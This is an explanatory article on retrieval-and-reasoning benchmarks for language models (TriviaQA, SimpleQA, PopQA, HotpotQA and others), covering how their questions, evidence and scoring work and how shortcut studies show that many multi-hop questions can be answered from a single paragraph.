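# Benchmarks that test retrieval and multi-step reasoning together in large language models: what each family measures

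## What does it mean for one benchmark to test retrieval and reasoning together?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some benchmarks mostly test knowledge and others mostly test reasoning. Once models could use search engines, researchers also wanted to know how well the models find information and then reason about it.

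The July 2025 survey *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) collected 46 benchmarks for testing retrieval and reasoning together. It treated six kinds of task as representative: quiz questions that need one fact, questions that chain several facts, searches for obscure information on the web, multiple-choice exams, competition mathematics, and programming problems. Solving an algebra problem does not obviously involve retrieving anything, so explaining why such different tests are grouped together takes a few concepts.

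### Parametric knowledge and retrieved text

A language model learns from a very large body of text and stores what it learns in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Its parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from training, without looking anything up. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that this knowledge stops growing when training ends. It may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it does not cover a client's private files or yesterday's news. A model with such a gap will often make up an answer.

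Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model while it answers, from a collection of documents (a corpus), a database or the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer.

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions from its product manuals. The system first cuts the manuals into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the system may reword it or split it into simpler ones. Then the retriever, the component that ranks the documents of a corpus by their relevance to a query, picks the best matches. Some retrievers compare words, which works well for names and part numbers but badly when the customer and the manual use different words for the same thing. Others compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and of each passage. The system may then reorder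 or trim the matches. It usually pastes the remaining passages into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a cut may split the crucial sentence, the right passage may rank eleventh when the system keeps ten, or the model may fail to use the right passage even when it is in the prompt.

In the simplest systems these steps run once, in a fixed order. A search agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing each query and page based on what it has found so far. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from other systems by who controls the process. While working on the question, an agent decides how many times to search, so a system that its designer set to always search three times is not an agent.

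### Reasoning and hops

"Reasoning" is the vaguer word. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing RAG and Reasoning*, offer a definition with retrieval systems in mind: a multi-step process that breaks a complex problem down, produces intermediate hypotheses and refines them into a solution. They write it as a chain of states. The state s₀ is the question, sₙ is the final answer, and each step has the form

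sᵢ₊₁ = Φ(sᵢ, Kₚ, Kᵣ)

where Kₚ is parametric knowledge, Kᵣ is retrieved text, and Φ is whatever the system does to get from one state to the next. On this definition plain lookup does not count as reasoning, because a problem is complex only if it needs those intermediate states or if looking something up would not settle it.

The formula also shows why measurement is hard. Every step uses both kinds of knowledge, but most benchmarks score only sₙ, which can be correct whichever source the crucial fact came from.

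A hop is one step from a known fact to the next fact needed for the answer. Three invented questions give an idea of the range:

- Which country has a cedar tree on its flag?
- In what year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House die?
- If x + y = 10 and xy = 21, what is x² + y²?

The flag question takes one hop because a system can find a page about the flag of Lebanon with a single search and copy the name from it. The Opera House question takes two hops. The system must identify the building's architect, Jørn Utzon, before it can look up the year he died, 2008. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls the entity that links the two steps, here Utzon, a bridge entity.

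The algebra problem has no hops in this sense. It needs the identity x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, and then 100 − 42 = 58. A search engine could supply the identity. It could also find the same exercise already solved on a homework site, which would give the system the answer without any algebra.

### Running the same questions under different conditions

Researchers run the same questions under different conditions to separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieves. In the closed-book condition, the model gets the question and no outside documents. In the search condition, the system finds its own documents. In the oracle condition, researchers give the model exactly the documents that contain the needed evidence.

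For the Opera House question, a closed-book run shows whether the model can produce the year from memory. In an oracle run, the tester supplies one page that names Utzon as the architect and another that gives the date of his death. If the model still fails, bad searching cannot be the reason. If it succeeds with these pages but fails when it has to find them itself, bad searching is the most likely cause.

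Tang and colleagues favour comparisons of this kind because a RAG score always has two possible explanations, either that the model already had the knowledge or that its answer depended on the evidence. They also caution that a right answer may come from memory even in the oracle condition, or when it has a good citation. They argue that a researcher must show both that the model could not answer without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer before crediting retrieval with a gain on a particular question.

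Some benchmarks add further conditions. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes four: the question alone, the question with the concepts needed to solve it, the question with only relevant documents, and the question with both relevant and distracting documents. A model that does better with the concepts than with the question alone was missing knowledge. If it does worse with only relevant documents than with the concepts, it has trouble extracting what it needs from them. Any further drop when distracting documents are added shows the effect of noise. "Retrieval" here means picking the useful parts out of a long input, which is a narrower task than finding the documents in the first place.

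The algebra problem has no obvious oracle document. It could be the identity, but a model that can handle competition mathematics hardly needs to look that up. The worked solution would give away the answer. When nobody can say which document a question needs, its author was probably not thinking about retrieval.

### The survey's six families

Li and colleagues assign each of their main benchmarks a primary retrieval challenge and a primary reasoning challenge. For TriviaQA, their single-hop example, the retrieval challenge is searching a large, noisy corpus, and the reasoning challenge is handling vague or ambiguous questions. HotpotQA, their multi-hop example, requires retrieving evidence from several Wikipedia articles and linking it by deduction. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, they describe the challenges as retrieving specialised academic knowledge and solving expert-level problems.

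On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system is supposed to find theorems, lemmas and formulas, then carry out exact algebra and logic. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it is supposed to draw on code repositories, documentation and forums such as Stack Overflow, then run its code, read the test output and fix the mistakes. BrowseComp requires persistent navigation of the live web to find obscure facts. For this benchmark, Li and colleagues stress planning and tool use, and class the reasoning as deductive.

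They also write that they deliberately chose benchmarks that require both external retrieval and deep internal reasoning. Half of the families don't seem to fit that description. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wanted to measure problem-solving ability, and they give the model only a problem. In the main task of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the model gets a problem statement with a few example tests. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) supplies questions and answer options, with some worked examples to show the format, but no documents.

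Li and colleagues say they drew their list of tests mainly from the systems they were surveying, so it consists largely of tests that the builders of retrieval systems chose to report. One of those systems, Search-o1, lets a model run searches while it reasons. Its builders tested it on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and also on MATH problems, LiveCodeBench and the science exam GPQA. Any test that builders run on a model with a search tool can therefore end up in a table of retrieval benchmarks.

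The survey appeared again in November 2025, in a conference volume, as *A Survey of RAG-Reasoning Systems in Large Language Models*.

### Two senses of "jointly"

A benchmark can test retrieval and reasoning jointly in two ways. It is joint by design if answering its questions requires both finding information and drawing an inference from it. It is joint by use if it was written for a model working alone and later given to a system that can search. The Opera House question may be joint by design, while the algebra problem can only be joint by use. The flag question doesn't fit either description well, since it takes some finding (or remembering) and almost no inference.

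How to read a score depends on whether the benchmark was designed to require both retrieval and reasoning. A set of algebra problems doesn't need outside text, so it is unsurprising if a search tool makes no difference. If the tool does raise the score, the system may have looked up a theorem it had forgotten or found the answer on a web page, and the score is the same in either case. On a benchmark designed to require both, a system that gains nothing from search has a problem worth investigating, unless it already knew the answers.

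A question requires a search only if the model does not already know the answer, so a benchmark's design can't fully ensure that a search is needed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a check on BrowseComp, whose questions are meant to be very hard to look up. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 still scored 44.5%, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Search added 28.5 points, bringing it to 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points from them, reaching 69.8%. The two final scores are about three points apart, although search contributed far more to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Broad general knowledge can be enough to answer questions without search, even if the questions never leaked into the training data.

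Questions also differ in how much searching they require. Some can be answered with one good query, while others require the system to keep revising its search based on earlier results. Here, "search-loop demand" refers to this need for repeated revision.

### Where the questions, evidence and marks come from

What a benchmark can measure depends largely on whether its questions come with evidence. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected trivia questions first, then gathered documents by sending each question to Bing and adding the Wikipedia pages of things the question mentions. Because a program gathered the documents, a document may contain the answer without supporting it. In the paper's own check, about 80% of the questions in the Wikipedia portion and 75% in the web portion could be answered from the documents.

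Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA by starting with the evidence rather than the question. They showed crowd workers two related paragraphs and had them write a question that needs both. Because the evidence for each question is already known, adding an oracle condition, in which the model is given the right paragraphs, takes almost no extra work.

BrowseComp provides questions and answers but no supporting pages, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct the evidence to build *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version with a fixed corpus. A model proposed web pages, and 14 students then checked them, which took more than 400 hours. Of the 1,266 questions, 830 remained.

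Benchmarks also differ in how they mark answers. For short free answers, Tang and colleagues list exact match, which requires full agreement with a reference answer, and token F1, which measures word overlap with it. Testers can instead use a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference.

| Family and example | Where the questions come from | Is evidence supplied? | Form of the answer | Grading | Described by |
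|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop: TriviaQA | About 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Yes, from web search and Wikipedia, about six documents per question | Short text | Exact match, token F1 | Joshi and colleagues |
| Multi-hop: HotpotQA | About 113,000 questions by crowd workers who saw pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Ten paragraphs, two of them relevant; or, in a harder setting, the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles | Short text, or yes/no | Exact match and token F1, with separate scores for the supporting sentences | Yang and colleagues |
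| Web browsing: BrowseComp | 1,266 fact-seeking questions, deliberately hard to look up | No; the system searches the live web | Short text | Model judge | Chen and colleagues |
| Multiple choice: MMLU-Pro | 12,032 questions from the older MMLU exam, a science website and two other question sets | No | One letter, from up to ten options | A program extracts the letter and compares it | Wang and colleagues |
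| Mathematics: MATH | 12,500 problems from American school competitions | No | A number or expression in a marked box | Exact match, after a program evens out differences in notation | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Code: LiveCodeBench | 511 problems, in the version that covers May 2023 to May 2024, from contests on three programming websites | No documents; a problem statement with example tests | A program or, in two of its four tasks, the output for a given input | Hidden tests for programs; a direct check for outputs | Jain and colleagues |

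The benchmarks in the bottom half of the table supply essentially no evidence, so a tester who wants to run them with search has to choose the corpus. Testers who choose different corpora are in effect running different tests.

### Doubtful labels in the survey

Some of the survey's entries need careful reading. For example, it lists over 650,000 items for TriviaQA, but these are combinations of question, answer and evidence document. The dataset has 95,000 distinct question-answer pairs, as shown in the table above.

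Several benchmarks also look misclassified. Li and colleagues list Humanity's Last Exam under multi-hop questions and assign it the same challenge as HotpotQA, connecting evidence scattered across several Wikipedia articles. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 expert questions, some multiple-choice and some with short exact answers, with an emphasis on very hard mathematics. The questions are meant to resist simple internet lookup, so that a system could not reach the answer by following links.

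Li and colleagues classify Bamboogle as multiple choice, but their entry for it lists no answer options and gives the output as natural language. Tang and colleagues describe it as a set of human-written two-hop questions, which would group it with HotpotQA.

GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, is also in the multi-hop group, although its entry does list answer options. This could mislead a researcher looking in that table for a multi-hop benchmark, because blind guessing gets about a quarter of GPQA's questions right.

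## What do single-hop questions such as TriviaQA measure?

A single-hop question needs one fact, which one passage can usually supply. Li and colleagues describe question sets of this kind as tests of "precise retrieval and fact recall". Whether a score reflects retrieval or recall depends on how the tester runs the questions. The original 2017 TriviaQA task gives the system documents to read. Later researchers also ran it closed-book, or let the system search a large corpus or the live web, as Search-o1 does. Papers report all three kinds of score under the name TriviaQA, but the scores are not comparable.

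### Trivia questions with evidence added afterwards

For many earlier reading tests, annotators read a passage and then wrote a question about it. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019) treats this as a source of bias, since the annotator has just seen the answer. Such questions tend to reuse the passage's wording, which makes them easy to match to the passage. Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written for other people.

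TriviaQA dropped questions of fewer than four words, then searched Bing for evidence using queries that left out the answer. It removed the trivia sites that supplied the questions from the top 50 results, along with any page whose URL contained "trivia", "question" or "answer", and then downloaded the top ten remaining pages. Without that filter, a system could often have found the answer on a quiz page.

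Finally, TriviaQA discarded every document that did not contain the answer string and assumed that the rest answered the question. Researchers call this assumption distant supervision. It saves a lot of human labour but can be wrong. For example, one question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that names the film but doesn't mention the campaign passes the filter without answering the question. Pages like this help explain why a human checker could answer only about four questions in five from the documents.

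The often-quoted figure of 650,000 comes from the web portion, which pairs each of the 95,956 questions with each of its pages separately. The test set is much smaller, with 9,509 questions in the web portion and 7,701 in the Wikipedia portion.

### Natural Questions

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, is the other standard single-hop set. It uses real, anonymised Google queries, so its questions come from people who wanted to know something. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name, or marked that the page had none. A person therefore decided whether the page answered the question, whereas TriviaQA relies on a string match.

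The public release has 307,373 training examples with one annotation each. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) reports 7,842 test examples with five annotations each, and human upper bounds of 87% for picking the long answer and 76% for the short one. Annotators often disagree about the exact short answer, so it is unrealistic to expect a system to reach 100%.

Trivia writers, who know the answer, also tend to include more clues than people typing questions into Google. One TriviaQA question describes a man who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue alone is enough to identify Brigham Young, and the others give a search engine more words to match.

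### Exact match and token F1

Both datasets have short answers, which a program can mark. Let p be the system's answer and A the list of answers that the key accepts. The usual script first evens out trivial differences by lower-casing everything and removing punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is all or nothing:

EM = 1 if p is identical to some answer a in A, and 0 otherwise

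Token F1 gives partial credit. Write |p| and |a| for the number of words in each answer and c for the number of words they share. Precision, c/|p|, is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer. Recall, c/|a|, is the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (|p| + |a|)

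If the key accepts several answers, the system gets the best score that any of them yields.

One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the reference answer is "Jack Higgins". If a chatbot replies "It is by the British writer Jack Higgins", the reply is correct, but exact match gives it 0 because the two strings differ. After the scoring script removes "the", the reply has seven words and shares two with the reference, so its token F1 is 4/9, or about 0.44. The wrong answer "Jack London" also gets 0 for exact match, but its F1 is 2/4, or 0.5, which is higher than the correct reply's.

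Aliases allow the scoring program to accept correct answers that share no words with the reference answer. For example, Jack Higgins was the pen name of Harry Patterson, so "Harry Patterson" is correct when the reference answer is "Jack Higgins". When the answer has a Wikipedia article, as about 93% did in a sample of 200, Joshi and colleagues also accept the other names that Wikipedia records for it. These lists are still incomplete. Of 100 answers from their neural baseline that the program had marked wrong, three were valid answers missing from the key, and another 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

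Researchers testing wordier models often loosen the rule. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, count a response as correct if it contains an accepted answer. This accepts the chatbot's sentence about Higgins, but it would also accept a reply that named five novelists, one of them Higgins.

### What is left of reasoning

Even when a system has the right passage, it must often recognize an answer that is worded differently from the question. Joshi and colleagues compared 100 TriviaQA questions with their Wikipedia evidence. In 69%, the sentence with the answer had a different grammatical structure from the question, and in 41% the two used synonyms, such as "known as" for "commonly called".

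For 40% of the questions, the system had to combine information from several sentences. In one passage, Perseus asks for divine help and Athena and Hermes then help "him" to kill Medusa, so the reader must work out who "him" is. About 17% of the questions needed outside knowledge. For example, one passage names the two members of Eurythmics, and the reader has to know that Annie Lennox is the woman. Sometimes the system had to choose between candidates. One question asks for the series in which Rebecca Front plays a particular detective, and the evidence lists all her roles.

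TriviaQA was hard in 2017, when the neural baseline answered 40% of the Wikipedia questions correctly. But it tests reading comprehension, not whether a system can decide where to search next. Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, rate both TriviaQA and Natural Questions as low in search-loop demand, because one passage is often enough to answer a question.

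### Popular facts and rare ones

In 2019 language models could answer few of these questions without documents. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got 4.1% of Natural Questions right by exact match. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes both TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. This is a serious problem for testing retrieval, because a system can ignore everything it retrieves and still do well.

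Mallen and colleagues built a question set called PopQA to find out which facts models remember. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for instance, a film, "director" and the director's name). They then used templates for 16 relations to turn these facts into about 14,000 questions. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, a convenient proxy for how often people discuss the subject on the web.

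One version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly closed-book, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% of those 4,000 right, and larger models improved almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. Popularity mattered less for some relations. Accuracy on questions about countries was high whether or not the subject was popular, probably because a subject's name often suggests its country.

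Mallen and colleagues then used a retriever called Contriever to add the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose by seven points, because retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and spoiled another 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the spoiled ones. Most of the spoiled answers therefore came from adding an unhelpful paragraph to a question GPT-3 could already answer.

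Retrieval hurt accuracy mostly on questions about popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that retrieves only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best system that used the same method for every question.

Retrieval therefore matters again on PopQA, at least for smaller models. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its exact-match score on PopQA was 12.7% without retrieval and 38.4% with a single round of it. Training the model to search repeatedly raised the score to 41.5%. Most of the improvement came from having documents at all, and the trained model's score levelled off after two or three rounds.

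### SimpleQA and its scoring

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI selected hard questions more directly for their benchmark SimpleQA. Human trainers wrote short factual questions and looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of the four models got it wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if the two trainers agreed. Each question also needed a single answer that would not change over time. This left 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

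SimpleQA replaces string matching with a model that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. Their F-score, which differs from token F1, combines the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o got 38.2% of all questions right, and o1-preview, the best model they tested, got 42.7%.

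Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. They also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and kept 1,000 in total. Some of their closed-book results, in per cent, are below.

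| Model | Correct, of all questions | Attempted | Correct, of those attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks below GPT-4o although it gave far fewer wrong answers. The second column minus the first gives the share of questions each model answered wrongly, which is about 16% for Claude Opus 4 and 63% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggested an alternative that subtracts a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. If that penalty equals the credit for a right answer, Claude Opus 4 scores slightly above zero and GPT-4o about minus 28. A SimpleQA ranking is therefore easier to interpret alongside how often each model declined to answer.

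Newer models have passed these figures. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, which collects scores on the original set, lists 74.0% for ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. Developers still use SimpleQA Verified to test memory. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, includes it with no tools allowed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has another closed-book test, with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were very likely in the models' training data.

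### Turning search on

Most of the difficulty disappears when models can search. Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified once models can use tools, and recommend the benchmark only for measuring parametric knowledge. On the original SimpleQA, the search company Linkup reached an F-score of 91.0% in March 2025, according to its chief executive, Philippe. About 3% of the questions are faulty, which leaves little room for higher scores. By August 2025, the AI company Reka considered SimpleQA close to saturation for models with search.

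This is because Wei and colleagues kept the questions that a model without search got wrong, which selects for facts that are hard to remember but not for facts that are hard to find. Trainers had to link a supporting web page for every answer, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A model can fail to remember a fact that is easy to find in an encyclopedia article whose title is in the question. Haas and colleagues labelled their 1,000 questions by type. Only 7.3% needed several steps, and 3.7% needed reasoning such as working out the gap between two dates.

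To make single-fact questions hard for a system with search, a benchmark has to choose them based on what the search returns. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this by collecting questions for which web results are conflicting, noisy or unhelpful. Poudel and colleagues rate it high in search-loop demand, since a system has to react to what it finds.

### How much a high score proves

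A high closed-book score is good evidence that a model can produce facts of that kind when a user asks for them one at a time, but weaker evidence that it will get them right in longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, first alone and then as part of a more complex request. The answers often did not match. For example, a model might give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in a short biography.

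A low closed-book score is also ambiguous, because a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck. Its test separates missing knowledge from failed recall by varying the task for each fact, from completing the original text to answering a closed-book or multiple-choice question.

Scores with search should be reported beside closed-book scores, especially on TriviaQA, where a strong model may do well from memory. Even the difference between the two scores can mislead, because it combines answers that retrieval corrected with answers it spoiled. On PopQA these were 17% and 10%, so the two should be counted separately, question by question. On SimpleQA with search, a high score now shows that the system can look up a well-documented fact and copy it correctly. Most competent systems can do that, so a low score is more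 informative. It points to a fault in something basic, such as the search tool, the reading of the page or the judge.

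## Do multi-hop questions such as HotpotQA force a model to combine documents?

A multi-hop question is supposed to need at least two lookups, but some can be answered with one. It may contain a clue that leads straight to the answer, or it may come with so few paragraphs that only one mentions the kind of thing the question asks for. Within a year of HotpotQA's release in 2018, two groups of researchers showed that many of its questions have one of these flaws.

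### Building questions from Wikipedia links

Yang and colleagues found in pilot studies that crowd workers could rarely write a meaningful multi-hop question about an arbitrary set of paragraphs. So they used Wikipedia's links, recording which other articles are linked from the opening paragraph of each English article. Suppose the paragraph on Radiohead links to the article on Thom Yorke. A worker shown both opening paragraphs can ask when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, with Yorke as the bridge entity.

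Not every link between pages leads to a good question. Many pages link to country pages but often have little in common with them, and workers struggle with technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore took bridge entities only from 591 hand-picked categories. The worker wrote the question and marked the sentences that support the answer.

Comparison questions have no bridge entity. For these, the worker saw paragraphs about two items from one of 42 lists of similar things and wrote a question such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some are yes/no questions, included because they can require both articles. For example, a system needs both articles to tell whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country, but the Iron Maiden article alone is enough to tell which of the two is from the UK. *Single Sequence Prediction over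 Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports a mix of 80% bridge questions and 20% comparison questions.

Yang and colleagues used the easier questions only for training. These were about 18,000 mostly single-hop questions and about 57,000 that their own models answered with confidence. The development set and each of the two test sets have 7,405 questions that those models could not answer with confidence. The models date from 2018, so these questions may be easy for current models.

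### One bridge question, step by step

One HotpotQA question concerns a member of the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and asks which band he had belonged to earlier. The intended route is as follows:

1. Find the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, a rock band from Seattle. The band's name is in the question, so a simple word search will do.
2. Read there that the frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the scheduled release of the band's debut album, "Apple". Wood is the bridge entity, and his name is not in the question.
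3. Search for Andrew Wood. This leads to the paragraph on an album called *Return to Olympus*, the only one by the band Malfunkshun, whose lead singer was Wood.
4. Answer "Malfunkshun".

The worker marked five sentences from the two paragraphs as support. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* also mentions that Wood was "later of Mother Love Bone" and that he died in 1990. A reader with only that paragraph could not confirm that he died just before "Apple" came out, but would very likely still answer "Malfunkshun". So even the example Yang and colleagues chose to illustrate their dataset has a shortcut.

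### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system gets the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight others that a word-matching program picked for their similarity to the question, all in random order. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find what it needs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

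Yang and colleagues tested one baseline model on HotpotQA in three conditions. Its token F1 on the development set was 63.6 with only the two right paragraphs, 58.3 with eight distractors added, and 34.4 when it had to find the paragraphs in all of Wikipedia. The distractors therefore lowered F1 by about 5 points, and having to find the paragraphs lowered it by another 24. The retriever put the needed paragraphs in its top ten only about 56% of the time.

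Nearly all of the drop was on bridge questions, where F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparison questions it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, because these questions usually contain both names the system has to look up. A full-wiki score on HotpotQA therefore mixes questions whose documents are hard to find with some whose documents are not.

The dataset also has a score for supporting sentences. A program compares the sentences that the system selects with those that the worker marked, and works out precision and recall as it does for words in an answer. A joint score then multiplies the two parts:

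P(joint) = P(answer) × P(sentences)
R(joint) = R(answer) × R(sentences)

Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of these products. Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and selects three of the five marked sentences and no others. Its answer is perfect, its sentence precision is 1 and its sentence recall is 0.6, so its joint F1 is 0.75. If the answer shares no words with the reference, joint F1 is zero regardless of which sentences the system selects. The baseline's joint F1 was 40.9 with ten paragraphs and 17.7 with all of Wikipedia.

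### Answering from a single paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses BERT, a Google language model, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately and produce an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8.

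One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find that the bonobo was formerly called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

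Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the ten paragraphs into account:

| What a reader needs | Share of bridge questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, when the paragraphs mention several universities |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government position of the woman who played a certain film role, when only one actress in the paragraphs held such a position |
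| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with two further descriptions of him |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues had judged only 6 of 100 sampled questions answerable from one of the two paragraphs. Min and colleagues used a different sample and also counted questions where a reader can skip a step because part of the wording is unnecessary or the other paragraphs contain no competing answer.

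People can use the shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two needed paragraphs missing. The students got an F1 of 82.1, against 87.4 for students who saw all ten paragraphs. Knowing what type of answer the question asks for is often enough to find the answer. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, their model still got an F1 of 52.1.

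Comparison questions held up better. On those that really need both paragraphs, the one-paragraph model scored close to chance.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests a model that scores each sentence without seeing the others and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. For example, one question asks which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. A system should first connect the family to the Oberoi Group, but another sentence describes a hotel company "with its head office in Delhi", which matches the question's wording well enough without that step. Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% probably overstates how many questions a system could answer this way.

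They also made a multiple-choice version, with the right answer and nine entities drawn at random from the documents. A model that saw only the question and the options got 68.0%. Two models that could also read the documents got 68.8% and 70.0%. Many of the random options were probably the wrong kind of thing, such as a person where the question asks for a city.

Harder distractors did less than one might expect to force models to combine documents. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight distractors with paragraphs especially likely to mislead their model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar distractors raised its F1 to 60.1.

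The one-paragraph model reached an F1 of only 38.4 when its paragraphs had to be retrieved from all of Wikipedia, mostly because retrieval failed. For instance, the word search missed the bonobo paragraph because the question doesn't mention bonobos. Giving the model 500 retrieved paragraphs raised its F1 only to 39.1, so a longer list of results did not make up for searching with the wrong words. When Min and colleagues added the two right paragraphs to those 500, F1 rose to 53.1, so the model could still answer many of the questions from one paragraph despite hundreds of distractors.

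### Testing for disconnected reasoning

These experiments show that a model can take shortcuts on HotpotQA, but a stronger model might still combine the paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on any model. They call it "disconnected reasoning" when a model reaches an answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. Their example is the question of which country became independent when the Cold War started. A careful reader finds the year, 1947, then looks for a country that became independent that year. If the paragraphs mention only one country's independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

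For a question with two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, the test has three steps:

1. Remove f₂ from the paragraphs and run the model. It gives an answer a₁ with confidence s(a₁).
2. Put f₂ back, remove f₁ and run the model again. It gives a₂ with confidence s(a₂).
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.

If that answer is right, the model got it without seeing both facts together. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's scores on this test and on the normal question, then average the results over all questions. This average estimates how much of the normal score the model could get without combining the facts. For a question with n facts, they try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways of dividing the facts into two groups, or seven ways for four facts. The question counts as cheatable if the model answers correctly under any of these divisions.

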